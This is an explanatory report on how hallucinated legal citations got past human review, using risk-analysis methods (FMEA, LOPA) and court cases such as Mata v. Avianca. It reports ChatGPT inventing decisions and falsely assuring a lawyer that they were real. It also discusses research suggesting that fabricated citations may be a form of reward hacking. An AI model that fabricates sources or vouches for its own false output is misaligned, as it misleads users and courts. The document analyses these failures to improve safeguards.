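# Generative AI failures that got past grounding and human review

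## What it means to credit a control, and how credited controls fail

Lawyers use generative AI to draft court filings, companies and city governments use it to answer the public on their websites, and search engines show its answers above the links. Some of what it writes is false. Organisations that use it generally know this, but many judge the risk small because they expect something to catch false statements in time: a professional who reads the draft, a source the answer must be based on, or a reader who can follow a link.

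A control is a step that should prevent an error or catch it before it does harm. It becomes a credited control when someone relies on it, formally or tacitly, to judge that a risk is low. An escape is an error that reaches a court, a customer or the public despite the controls. The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, the 2023 case in which lawyers in a New York federal court cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

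### How a language model comes to cite a decision that does not exist

Hallucination is the usual word for language model output that is false or has no source. One kind is a fabricated citation, a reference to a work or decision that does not exist.

Part of the cause lies in pretraining, the stage in which developers fit a model to the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this stage produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Any language model can also be used to sort valid statements from errors, and they show that its error rate in writing is, roughly, at least twice its error rate in sorting. Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, but hopeless for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from anything else about a person.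 If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

A case citation has a very regular form (party names, volume, page, court, year), which a model sees many times. But the page number for a given case is about as arbitrary as a birthday, so one would expect a model to produce perfectly formatted citations with false content.

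Post-training, in which developers adjust the model towards answers that score well, could remove such guesses but often does not. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues asked one leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Human graders also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

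*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured the effect for citations by putting 900 questions on US federal case law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models and varying only the wording of the request. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misdescribed source rose from 34% to 74% in post-trained models. The rise was large in all three fields. It did not occur in models straight out of pretraining, though those rarely cite anything.

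These percentages are not rates for ordinary use, because a third of the questions had no correct citation by design and the study included no commercial frontier model. Naboulsi also leaves the cause open, since models that simply follow instructions would behave the same way. But legal drafters normally ask for supporting authorities, so an effect in this direction is unwelcome in their work even if its size differs.

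### What grounding and human review add

Grounding means having the model answer from retrieved documents instead of from its training alone. Software searches a collection for passages that match the question and places them in the prompt. The model writes its answer from those passages, often with links. It doesn't have to reconstruct a page number from statistical patterns, so grounding should help a good deal with invented cases.

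Grounding a model in retrieved documents does not eliminate errors, because the search can return the wrong passage and the model can write something that the right passage does not say. Naboulsi, citing Magesh and colleagues (2025), gives a hallucination rate of 17 to 33% for commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis also covers search-and-retrieval models. An answer supported by its source can still be wrong, because the source may be out of date or wrong on the question asked. A system that only matches answers to documents does not check whether the documents are reliable.

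Human review should add a person who can check the text against outside facts. In practice, the term can mean reading the draft for sense and style, or it can mean a citation check, in which the reviewer looks up each cited source to confirm that it exists and says what the draft claims. Naboulsi points out that a fabricated citation looks exactly as well supported as a real one to a reader who looks nothing up. Reading alone is therefore good for finding clumsy mistakes, but it is likely to miss fabricated citations because they usually don't look wrong.

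Naboulsi's automated search of five indexes agreed with blind human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because a search can fail either because a work does not exist or because the index does not cover it. Reviewers can also miss failures because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists this bias among the human conditions that influence whether anyone detects a technical failure.

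### One row of a failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) gives engineers a standard way to record how much they rely on a check. A team lists the ways each part of a process can fail and rates each failure mode, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection. A detection rating of 1 means that someone will almost certainly catch the failure, and 10 means that almost nobody will. The team then multiplies the three ratings into a risk priority number (RPN) and uses it to decide which failures most need attention (Kim, Juneja and Viscariello, 2024, *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*).

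One failure mode of an AI drafting tool is "cites a decision that does not exist". For severity, a manual from the software maker Siemens gives 7 or 8 to the loss of a product's primary function and keeps 9 and 10 for hazards. A brief that rests on an invented decision has lost its function, so 8 seems fair. If one draft in twenty contains an invented decision, occurrence is 7 on the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) scale, which is reprinted in iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference*. With no check, detection is 10.

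The team now adds a control, "a lawyer reviews the draft before filing", and lowers the detection score to 3 because it expects the lawyer to notice the error. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives the same score, in a worked example, to a faulty model output that should be fairly easy to spot.

| Failure mode | Current control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
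|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a decision that does not exist | None | 8 | 7 | 10 | 560 |
| Cites a decision that does not exist | A lawyer reviews the draft before filing | 8 | 7 | 3 | 168 |

The ratings are illustrative. The apparent risk has fallen by 70 per cent entirely because of the rating of 3. The tool still invents as many decisions as before, and an invented decision does as much damage in court.

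Published analyses work in the same way. *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* includes a row for a patient who lies in the wrong position although the positioning system shows her within tolerance. The row lists imaging and several other current controls, and has a detection rating of 2.8 and an RPN of 95. If the detection rating were 10, the RPN would be 338.

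Whether a 3 is realistic for a lawyer's review depends on the share of errors the lawyer misses. Radiotherapy has a detection scale that ties each rating to the share of errors that go undetected, and Kim and colleagues give several points on it. A failure that goes undetected about 2% of the time rates 4.7, so a 3 would mean that the lawyer misses less than about 2% of errors. A single check that catches 84% of errors rates 8. They also cite an earlier study in which physicists' review of treatment plans caught 38% of the errors that reached it, which rates 10. If lawyers caught invented decisions at that rate, naming the review in the table would earn no credit, and the RPN would be 560 again.

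Teams rarely have such data. Kim and colleagues note that published ratings often come from expert consensus. For one type of dose error, the consensus rating implied that 2% went undetected, while their clinic's records suggested about 6%. They did not consider the two figures inconsistent, because so few errors were on record. O'Reilly's *FMEA Severity, Occurrence, Detection Tables*, one of the looser guides, lets the team choose the levels of the scale.

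Practitioners know that detection ratings are easy to flatter, and some have built in defences:

- AIAG (2020), in an errata sheet to the car industry's FMEA handbook, assigns a detection rating of 7 to a new and unproven test method. Few firms have tested their review of AI drafts, and a 7 in the example would give an RPN of 392.
- The quick-reference guide *FMEA* (1997) puts better detection last among the remedies, after removing the cause and reducing occurrence.
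- In *A Modular System for Treating Moving Anatomical Targets With Scanned Ion Beams*, the team rated every failure as if no safety check were in place, and treated any severity above 5 as high risk whatever the product. On those rules the invented decision stays at 560.

### What a safeguard has to satisfy before it earns credit

FMEA largely leaves it to the team to decide how much credit a control gets. The chemical industry went further with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which requires a safeguard to meet set conditions before it gets any credit. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), companies wanted the method because the loudest or most persistent person sometimes won arguments over the number and strength of safeguards.

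A LOPA starts from how often something goes wrong and reduces that figure for each layer of protection. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through the filling of a petrol tank. Operators connect the wrong tank once in 200 attempts and fill tanks 50 times a year, so without protection this mistake alone could cause an overfill every four years. A layer that fails one time in ten would reduce that to one overfill every forty years. Because the reductions multiply, crediting a layer that does not deserve it distorts the result badly.

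AIChE's *LOPA — A Valuable Risk-Reduction Tool* requires a credited layer to be effective, independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, and auditable.

A safeguard is effective if it prevents the harm in question when it works as designed. Colin Chambers, who has reviewed many such studies for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out a fuller test in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (2016). A complete layer has to "detect – think – do", and companies that claim credit for an operator often consider only the detecting. For an AI draft, a reviewer would have to look for the cited decision and not find it, conclude that it is imaginary and not merely missing from the database, and stop the filing before the deadline. A reviewer who reads only for style would not detect the problem.

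Independence is the condition people most easily overlook. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from the consultancy Primatech, gives the plainest case: if an operator's error causes the problem, an action by the same operator cannot count as the safeguard. Equipment can share a weakness too. In Chambers's tank example, a high-level alarm takes its reading from the same gauge that controls the filling. The alarm may earn some credit against a ship that pumps too much fuel, but none against a stuck gauge, which would disable the alarm as well. Chambers reports that HSE also refuses credit where the operator relies on the control system's own sensor or has other demands on his time. A model used to confirm its own citations resembles the alarm on the stuck gauge, and a busy reviewer who trusts the drafter's word is not much better.

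An auditable safeguard leaves evidence that it is in place and works. For a citation check, that could be a list of the court decisions someone opened, with that person's name and the date. A general statement that a lawyer reviewed the draft would not be enough.

Engineers wrote these conditions for valves, alarms and plant operators, so applying them to a person who reads a text is an analogy. The failure rates transfer worst. Even within the process industry, Chambers finds that claims about human reliability are optimistic and that many were made at a desk by people who had not looked at how operators do the task. The conditions seem to transfer well, because each is a question one can ask about any check without knowing its failure rate.

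### Five ways in which a credited control fails

When an error escapes, the control that someone had credited has failed in at least one of five ways.

- An absent control never existed, although someone assumed it did. Everyone in the house believes there is a smoke alarm in the hall, and nobody ever fitted one.
- A skipped control existed on paper, but nobody carried it out this time. The driver always checks the tyres before a long trip, except that today he is late.
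- An incapable control took place and could not have detected this kind of error. A spell-checker passes "form" where the writer meant "from".
- A dependent control takes its verdict from the output, person or model that it should be checking. A man tests his watch against a clock that he set by the same watch.
- An overridden control signalled the problem, and someone ignored it. The fuel light comes on and the driver passes the last petrol station.

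One case can involve several of these failures. Suppose an office requires a second person to look up every reference, but she asks the drafter whether the references are sound instead. She has skipped the control the office credited and replaced it with one that depends on the drafter.

The label also depends on what someone credited. Suppose a lawyer reads a brief closely but never opens a database. If his firm relied on "review", the review took place but was incapable of catching a fabricated citation. If it relied on a citation check, he skipped the check. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A firm can address skipped checks by requiring a record of each one, but closer reading will not reveal that a well-formed citation refers to a case that doesn't exist.

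### Formal and tacit credit

Credit is formal when a team has written it down, as in the detection column of an FMEA or the list of layers in a LOPA. Anyone can then see which control the team relied on and how heavily. Organisations that use language models have seldom published such records. Their credit is tacit, and outsiders have to infer it from other documents.

Four kinds of document help show what an organization believed about its controls before a failure, but they are not equally good evidence. A professional rule that makes lawyers answerable for what they sign shows what courts expect, but not that anyone at a firm considered the rule when deciding that a chatbot was safe to use. A company's public claim that its answers come from official sources shows what it wanted customers to rely on, but may be little more than marketing. A firm's written policy is closest to a formal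 analysis because it names a step and a person, though it cannot show that anyone took the step. An argument in litigation, such as that the customer could have checked another page, is the weakest evidence of what the company believed beforehand, because its lawyers made it after the harm and with an interest in the outcome.

Credit inferred from such documents is a reconstruction, and any account of a case has to label it as one and keep it separate from what a court, an audit or the company's own statement establishes. For example, a ruling may establish that nobody looked up a citation, but the claim that the firm had judged the risk low because it expected someone to look it up is usually a reconstruction, however plausible. Without a written analysis, there is also no detection rating to recover, and a reconstruction can show only that somebody appears to have counted on the check.

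## A lawyer's signature as the check: Mata v. Avianca

Mata v. Avianca is a good case to start with because the lawyers had to explain under oath what they had checked. Their answers are in Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (22 June 2023), which penalised them. Castel was deciding whether they had acted in bad faith. He did not sort their failures into skipped, dependent or overridden controls, so those labels are an interpretation of his findings.

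Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. His lawyer was Steven Schwartz of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman. Avianca moved the case from state court to a federal court where Schwartz could not practise, so his colleague Peter LoDuca became the lawyer of record and signed the papers. This nominally put a second lawyer between Schwartz's drafts and the court, though Schwartz kept doing all the legal work.

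In January 2023 Avianca asked Castel to dismiss the case. It argued that Mata had missed the two-year deadline for passengers to sue under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted to reply that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period, and he needed court decisions to support that argument.

### What Schwartz checked

Schwartz had practised only in state courts, and the firm's research database, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal decisions. The firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the databases most American lawyers use. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family but had never used it, and he assumed it was "like a super search engine".

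Schwartz relied on that assumption as a safeguard against nonexistent cases. A search engine may lead a lawyer to an irrelevant decision, but normally a court has at least issued it. ChatGPT was composing cases rather than retrieving them, so the safeguard was absent.

Schwartz first prompted ChatGPT to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy stopped the limitation period. The reply was general and cited no decisions. It also wrongly said that the answer depends on the law of the country where the passenger sues; Castel notes that courts have generally read the treaty as aiming at a uniform period. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings in federal cases, and for "more cases". None of these prompts allowed for the possibility that no such case existed. Castel found that the chatbot "complied by making them up". This fits Naboulsi's later finding that fabrications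 rose when prompts demanded citations.

Schwartz testified that he was able to authenticate two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase, which was at least a check of whether they existed. The opinion does not name the two cases or record whether he also searched Fastcase for the others. If he didn't, he skipped the check for most of his authorities. If he did and found nothing, he had a weak warning, since a federal decision could be missing from Fastcase because the firm's subscription did not cover it. But he also knew of free websites that display a reported decision when someone enters its citation, and using one would have been a better check that took only a few minutes.

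Checking that every cited case existed would still have left errors in the brief. Castel found that the real decisions it cited, except for one and part of another, did not support the points for which Schwartz cited them. A lawyer would have had to read the decisions to find those errors.

Schwartz also looked for the full text of Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, one of the most useful invented decisions, and could not find it. The failed search was the right warning, but he dismissed it because, as he told Castel, he did not believe that the website could produce completely fabricated cases. In the "detect – think – do" terms that Chambers uses for plant operators, Schwartz detected the problem, drew the wrong conclusion and therefore did nothing.

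It is uncertain when he made this search. Castel reads the testimony as apparently meaning that Schwartz knew before the first filing, on 1 March, that "Varghese" could not be found, but adds that the answer could also refer to the second filing, on 25 April. The timing affects how the failure is classified. If Schwartz searched before the first filing, he ignored a warning that could have stopped the error from reaching the court. If he searched only in April, he made the first filing without looking up "Varghese" and ignored the warning later. Castel did not need to settle the point, because either way Schwartz knew before making a submission to the court and kept silent.

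At the time of the first filing, Schwartz did not have the full text of any decision ChatGPT had given him, and he quoted from the chatbot's excerpts. According to Inner City Press, whose reporter took live notes at the sanctions hearing, he denied that he usually cites cases without reading them and said he did so this time because he believed ChatGPT was a search engine. If that is accurate, his usual practice of reading cases before citing them would probably have exposed the fabrications, but he skipped it when he used ChatGPT for the first time.

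### LoDuca's reading for "flow"

On 1 March LoDuca signed and filed the brief under penalty of perjury. He testified that when he read it he "was basically looking for a flow" and making sure there was nothing untoward and no large grammatical errors. He did not open any of the decisions it cited. Castel found no evidence that LoDuca asked Schwartz how he had done the research or whether he had found any decisions against their position.

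LoDuca explained that he had trusted the work of a colleague of more than twenty-five years. This is the clearest evidence of tacit credit in the case because it comes from the person who gave that credit, although he offered the explanation only after the judge had threatened him with sanctions.

By signing the filing, LoDuca certified that he had inquired into the law, but he had not. He trusted Schwartz instead, so his approval depended on Schwartz's work. He did read the filing, but only for flow, which could not reveal that a case was invented.

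Schwartz's twenty-five years of sound work would be a fair reason to trust him, but that work was on state-court cases that he had researched in the usual way. LoDuca knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law, the Montreal Convention and bankruptcy stays, and how limited the firm's research tools were. Castel counted this against LoDuca.

In a failure mode and effects analysis, the entry "a lawyer reviews the draft before filing" would accurately describe what LoDuca did. The worked example in the previous section gave that entry a detection rating of 3, but LoDuca's review would deserve a 10 for invented cases.

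### Warnings from Avianca and the court

The error had now got past review and reached the court. Avianca's lawyers took two weeks to find it. In a five-page reply of 15 March, they wrote that they could not locate most of the cases and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. They gave the names and citations of seven they could not find, using quotation marks to distinguish them from real cases.

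LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but did not tell LoDuca about the warning it contained. He thought that ChatGPT must be finding the cases somewhere, and that they might be unpublished, under appeal or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up", he testified. None of these explanations fits "Varghese", which was cited to the Federal Reporter, the published series of federal appeals court decisions. Looking up the cited page would have shown whether the decision was there.

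The court then searched for the cases itself and could not find several of them. On 11 April Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of eight decisions or have the case dismissed, and on 12 April he added a ninth, Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines. Schwartz understood from these orders that the court could not find the cases. LoDuca handed the search to Schwartz and asked for more time, saying he was on vacation. This was false, since Schwartz was the one who was away. Castel found that the lie helped to conceal who was doing the work.

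The order to produce copies was a weaker check here because ChatGPT could write the missing decisions too. Such an order should normally be a much stronger check than a request for assurances, since nobody has a copy of a decision that does not exist. On 25 April Schwartz drafted an affidavit with excerpts from eight decisions, six of them invented by ChatGPT. He carried it about twenty feet to LoDuca, who looked it over and signed it. (In an earlier declaration, Schwartz had said the signing took place in his own office.) In the affidavit, LoDuca attributed the excerpts to an unnamed "online database" and stated that "Zicherman" could not be found.

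The exhibits were a very clear example of a dependent control, since the fabricated opinions came from the same source whose reliability the judge was questioning. LoDuca relied on Schwartz for the second signature, as he had for the first. He noticed that the cases were incomplete but assumed they were the best Schwartz could find.

Avianca's lawyers again checked the cases, something neither of Mata's lawyers had done properly. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, they report searching Westlaw for the citations and PACER, the federal courts' public record system, for the docket numbers on the supposed opinions. The Westlaw search found nothing, and the docket numbers belonged to different cases. On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned, and later extended the order to Schwartz and the firm.

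Schwartz admitted on 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT and were bogus, ten weeks after Avianca had first questioned them. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and the firm. He also required them to write to Mata and to each judge credited with a fake opinion. He suggested the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth after Avianca's reply or the April orders.

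### Whether Schwartz asked ChatGPT before filing

The court record does not establish that Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real before he filed them. In a popular version of the story, he verified them this way and filed them after it answered yes. Press accounts of the hearing encouraged the reading that the chatbot deceived him. Neumeister (2023) reported for the Associated Press that two lawyers blamed ChatGPT for tricking them, and Weiser and Schweber (2023), in *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*, quoted Schwartz as saying he "did not comprehend" that the chatbot could lead him astray. Both are fair reports of what the lawyers said.

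Schwartz attached undated smartphone screenshots to his affidavit of 25 May. In them he asks whether "Varghese" is a real case and whether the others are fake, and ChatGPT replies that the cases are real and available in the usual databases. He swore that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content". Castel thought this strongly suggested that Schwartz had asked these questions before one of the two filings.

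On 6 June Schwartz gave a different account. He now said that the order of 4 May had made him doubt the cases, and that he questioned ChatGPT only after that, when he already suspected that "Varghese" was not real. He said that ChatGPT's replies that the case was real confirmed his suspicion. He had first used the screenshots of this exchange to show that ChatGPT had misled him, and now used them to show that he had not believed its answers.

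Castel did not decide which account was true, but he treated the change of story as undermining Schwartz's credibility and supporting a finding of bad faith. On the June account, the questions to ChatGPT were not a check before either filing. The May affidavit suggests that they were a check, though not an independent one, with the usual problems of using an AI system as the verifier.

The popular version also leaves out that Schwartz searched for "Varghese" outside the chatbot, correctly found no such case, and cited it anyway. This check is more instructive than his questions to ChatGPT, because a rule against asking ChatGPT to verify its own citations would not stop a lawyer from citing a case he had failed to find.

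### Which flaws in "Varghese" a reader could see

Like a real opinion, the fake one named a panel of three actual judges, had a docket number and discussed the right treaty. Castel nevertheless called its legal analysis "gibberish". A reader could see some of the defects he listed in the opinion itself, but would have had to check other sources to find the others.

| Flaw in the fake opinion | What it takes to notice it |
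|---|---|
| Susan Varghese's claim over a death becomes Anish Varghese's claim over an overbooked flight | Reading with some attention |
| Quotation marks do not pair up, and the text stops without a conclusion | Reading with some attention |
| The plaintiff's bankruptcy changes from one legal type (Chapter 7) to another (Chapter 13) without explanation | Reading, with some knowledge of bankruptcy law |
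| One of the three judges belongs to a different appeals court | Knowing the judges or looking them up |
| The Federal Reporter citation belongs to J.D. v. Azar | Looking up the citation |
| The docket number belongs to Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General | Looking up the docket |
| Four of the decisions it relies on do not exist | Looking up each decision |
| Two more have the names of real decisions but the wrong citations | Comparing the citation as well as the name |
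| Six real decisions, correctly cited, lack the quoted words or do not support the point | Opening and reading each decision |

The judge from another court is a weak sign of fabrication, because American appeals judges sometimes sit as visitors. The last three rows show that "looking up a citation" covers several checks of different strength. Castel goes through twelve authorities cited in "Varghese". A search that accepted any matching name would have flagged four of them, and one that also compared citations would have flagged six. The other six are real sources that the fake opinion misquotes or misdescribes, and someone would have had to read them to catch the errors.

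The visible flaws could not have alerted LoDuca on 1 March, because the brief he read for flow contained citations and quotations but did not have the muddled text of "Varghese" attached. Careful reading could have helped only from 25 April, when he had the excerpts as exhibits to his own affidavit. Castel found that the opening passages alone would have shown that "Varghese" was inconsistent and nonsensical. Another exhibit, "Petersen", seemed to confuse the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cited itself as a precedent.

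Readers can't count on finding muddled plots and unpaired quotation marks, because a model that wrote better could invent a case without them. Looking up the citation would still expose the fake, since an opinion that no court issued has no page in the Federal Reporter.

### What Rule 11 requires

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives a lawyer's signature its legal weight. A lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that, to the best of his knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law, which does not include invented decisions, or on a serious argument for changing it. After filing, a lawyer who learns that an argument has no merit and keeps advocating it also breaks the rule, and Castel treats failure to correct an earlier statement as continued advocacy.

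The court can impose penalties no heavier than needed to deter a repetition. If the opponent asks for them, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and the opponent need only show that the lawyer's conduct was unreasonable. If the judge acts on his own initiative, as Castel did, he must find bad faith. Castel held that LoDuca acted in bad faith because he signed after making no inquiry at all, whereas a poor inquiry might only have been unreasonable. For Schwartz, Castel relied on the April affidavit. Sloppy research alone would not have been enough, but Schwartz had strong reason to think that "Varghese" and "Zicherman" did not exist and avoided finding out.

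The rule does not spell out the steps of a reasonable inquiry. In a later case, Park v. Kim (2024), the federal appeals court for New York said that lawyers must read and confirm the authorities they rely on. A judge in the same district as Mata has since applied that requirement, according to The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

### Why a duty to check is not a check

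When LoDuca signed, he took on a duty that made him answerable for any errors that got through. Signing was not a detection step, which is a check that a person performs on the draft at a particular time and whose result differs if the draft contains an error. His signature did not make the draft more accurate, and it would have looked the same if he had opened every case.

The duty may still deserve some credit. Castel quotes the Supreme Court's view that Rule 11 creates an incentive to "stop, think and investigate more carefully" before filing. Many lawyers presumably check their citations partly because they fear sanctions, and their briefs never appear in a sanctions opinion, so the published cases cannot show how often the duty works. But the duty helps only by getting people to check. A risk analysis that lists both "the lawyer certifies the brief" and "the lawyer checks the citations"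 as controls would count much the same protection twice.

The incentive also depends on what the lawyer believes can go wrong. A lawyer who thinks ChatGPT is a search engine may carefully check whether a case is relevant without considering whether it exists.

A later case from the same district shows that the threat of sanctions may not deter even a lawyer who knows the danger. The National Law Review reports that in Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief filed in June 2025 did not exist. The court ordered the lawyer to explain himself, and his written response contained another false citation. So did the reply brief he proposed to file while the matter was pending. He had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked its citations himself. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* reports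 that Judge Katherine Polk Failla concluded that neither court orders nor the threat of sanctions had deterred him. In February 2026 she entered judgment against his client.

A signature may not even show that the lawyer has seen the filing. The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* describes litigation in which a lawyer let other people use his credentials for the court's electronic filing system, and they filed papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One set of papers carried his typed signature and a leftover line from an AI tool introducing a "revised and more coherent version of the text".

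A risk analysis could count the check behind the signature only if the check left its own record, such as a signed and dated list of the decisions someone opened. For the Mata brief, that list would have had blanks next to the invented cases, and LoDuca could have seen them without knowing anything about the Montreal Convention. The remedies Castel records at the Levidow firm were a larger Fastcase subscription and training on technology and notarisation. The subscription helps because it makes a failed search more informative. But neither remedy ensures that anyone runs the search, and a firm with formal AI policies has since let the same kind of error through.

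### Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty and the "typical" check

Schwartz and LoDuca eventually told the court which checks they had skipped. In Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty, which a magistrate judge of the same court decided on 29 April 2026, the lawyer swore to a check that nobody had carried out, though it would have been quite a good one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reprints long passages of the ruling.

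Tricia Lindsay had signed two briefs that cited nonexistent cases. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could locate the case by name, or if the citation led to something with no bearing on the point. He excluded real cases cited with a wrong page number or name, and even real cases whose holdings the brief had completely mischaracterised.

Gorenstein ordered Lindsay to describe in detail how she had drafted the briefs. She described her "typical" process, in which she manually checks case names, docket numbers and reporter citations against primary sources in legal databases and verifies that the authorities support her points. She did not swear that she had followed this process for the two briefs, but Gorenstein took that to be the clear implication. He found the claim obviously false because a manual check of any fabricated citation would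 have exposed it instantly.

His reasoning depends on the kind of error. A search for a case that does not exist almost never succeeds, so several such cases in a finished brief are good evidence that nobody acted on a search. Misdescribed holdings would be much weaker evidence, because a careful reader can miss them. The inference may still have a gap, since a lawyer could run the search, find nothing and cite the case anyway, as Schwartz did with "Varghese" in Mata. That lawyer would have ignored the result of the check instead of skipping it, which would contradict Lindsay's account just as badly. Gorenstein found that Lindsay had failed to check.

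Lindsay never admitted to using a chatbot. She first credited "established legal research platforms" and later suggested, without giving specifics, that AI features in LexisNexis might have produced the citations. Gorenstein found no evidence that such a platform had invented them. He reasoned that either a person had made them up on purpose or an AI system had generated them. Since Lindsay denied having had any human help, he inferred that she had used an AI program, but he did not identify a particular tool in the ruling.

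He fined her $2,500. He found bad faith partly because the false citations continued after his orders. Two months after the first order, she filed an appeal brief with two fabricated citations, and in October 2025 opposing counsel identified eight more suspect ones in another of her filings.

Lindsay's description shows why a written procedure deserves little credit by itself. It lists the right steps in a sensible order, and covers both whether a cited case exists and whether it supports the point it is cited for. A risk manager who read it beforehand might well have given it a favourable detection rating. An auditor who asked for the cross-check results for these two briefs would presumably have found the problem, because an invented case could have had no genuine match.

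As in Mata, the opposing side exposed the errors. According to Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, two defendants pointed them out in a joint reply. A third defendant's reply to the same lawyer did not mention the invented cases, and the court later refused that defendant's request for legal fees.

Opposing lawyers are a useful check because they are independent of the drafter, usually have good databases, and gain from finding a mistake. But they do not always look. Barago recounts that in Noland v. Land of the Free, a 2025 California case, opposing counsel apparently learned of numerous fabricated quotations only when the court raised them. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* notes that lawyers have no affirmative duty to police every filing by the other side, although recent rulings lean towards expecting them to check its citations.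 By the time opposing lawyers find an invented case, it is already before a judge.

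## Several reviewers, each relying on another

Firms can have more than one lawyer read a brief to try to catch an invented case before a judge sees it. How much the second reader helps depends on whether the two are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss a given kind of error when the first has missed it. For example, if two lawyers are each supposed to look up every citation and the first skips a line because he is tired, the second still has her usual chance of finding the invented case on that line. A risk analyst can multiply the two reviewers' miss rates, as LOPA does with its layers of protection, only if the reviewers are independent.

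Two reviewers' checks can fail to be independent even if the reviewers never speak, for example when both search the same incomplete database. More often, the checks fail to be independent because the reviewers rely on each other. A partner who assumes that the drafter has opened the cases will read for argument and style, so she misses an invented case whenever the drafter has not checked for it. LoDuca relied on Schwartz in this way in Mata. A drafter can also check less because she knows a partner will read the draft. If both happen with the same brief, nobody opens the cases, and two readers may do worse than one lawyer who knows that nobody else will look.

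### Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority

In January 2025 a jury returned a $24 million verdict against the Chicago Housing Authority (CHA) over brain damage that two children suffered from lead paint in one of its apartments. In March, CHA's lawyers at Goldberg Segalla, a firm of about 440 attorneys, filed a post-trial motion challenging the verdict.

One of their complaints was that the trial judge, Thomas Cushing, had barred CHA from suggesting that the children had absorbed lead from other sources, such as dirt, unless an expert could connect those sources to the children. The motion cited Mack v. Anderson, a case invented by ChatGPT, in which the Supreme Court had supposedly allowed this kind of evidence. The citation was to the reports of the Illinois Appellate Court, an odd place for a Supreme Court decision, so an attentive Illinois lawyer might have become suspicious without looking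 anything up. The plaintiffs' lawyers looked up the case and wrote on 20 May that, as far as they could tell, it did not exist.

Judge Cushing described the firm's review in his sanctions order of 5 December 2025 in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, a case in the Circuit Court of Cook County. He relied largely on what the lawyers told him at a hearing on 17 July, where nobody was under oath, and on their later written submissions.

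| Lawyer | Part in the motion | What the lawyer checked, according to the order | Whom or what the lawyer relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danielle Malaty, partner | Researched and drafted portions, including the one that cited Mack | Did not check the cases ChatGPT gave her | Review by Woods, O'Connell and Mason |
| Daniel Woods, partner | Received Malaty's drafts | No information | No information |
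| William O'Connell, co-head of the appellate group | Led the team that prepared the motion | No information | No information |
| Larry Mason, lead counsel | Signed the motion | Typos and facts from the trial | O'Connell's expertise and the firm's ban on AI |

Malaty told Cushing that she knew ChatGPT could hallucinate but had not understood that it could make up the names and publication details of cases. She was one of several lawyers at the firm who had written articles warning against accepting AI output without verifying it. She said she expected her work to pass through several layers of review and was not the final signatory. She did not tell her colleagues that nobody had yet read the cases.

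Mason gave the finished draft what he called "a final look-through" before sending it to the client. He said that nobody, himself included, had expected him to check more than 58 cases. He planned to read them when he prepared to argue the motion. He had avoided the authorities on other sources of lead in particular, because he "kept losing that one". Signing may not have required much of him either, because according to the firm's later submission, the lawyers who helped him sent finished documents to his assistant, who filed them on a template that already contained his electronic signature.

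So Malaty relied on the people after her, and Mason on the people before him. Cushing does not identify anyone whose job it was to open the cited cases. Malaty said the lawyers had not discussed Mack before the plaintiffs questioned it, and Mason knew of no such discussion. On this evidence, it seems that no citation check was in place, although at least two partners believed there was one. But Woods or O'Connell may have understood the check to be his job and skipped it.

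### How the ban on AI affected the review

From July 2023 to 12 March 2025, Goldberg Segalla prohibited its lawyers from using AI without approval from the IT department and firm leadership. From then until June, the policy required lawyers who used AI to review its output meticulously. Malaty began using ChatGPT on the case on 6 January, and Mason filed the post-trial motion on 17 March, five days after the policy changed. The ban therefore covered two earlier motions Malaty had worked on and probably most of her work on this one.

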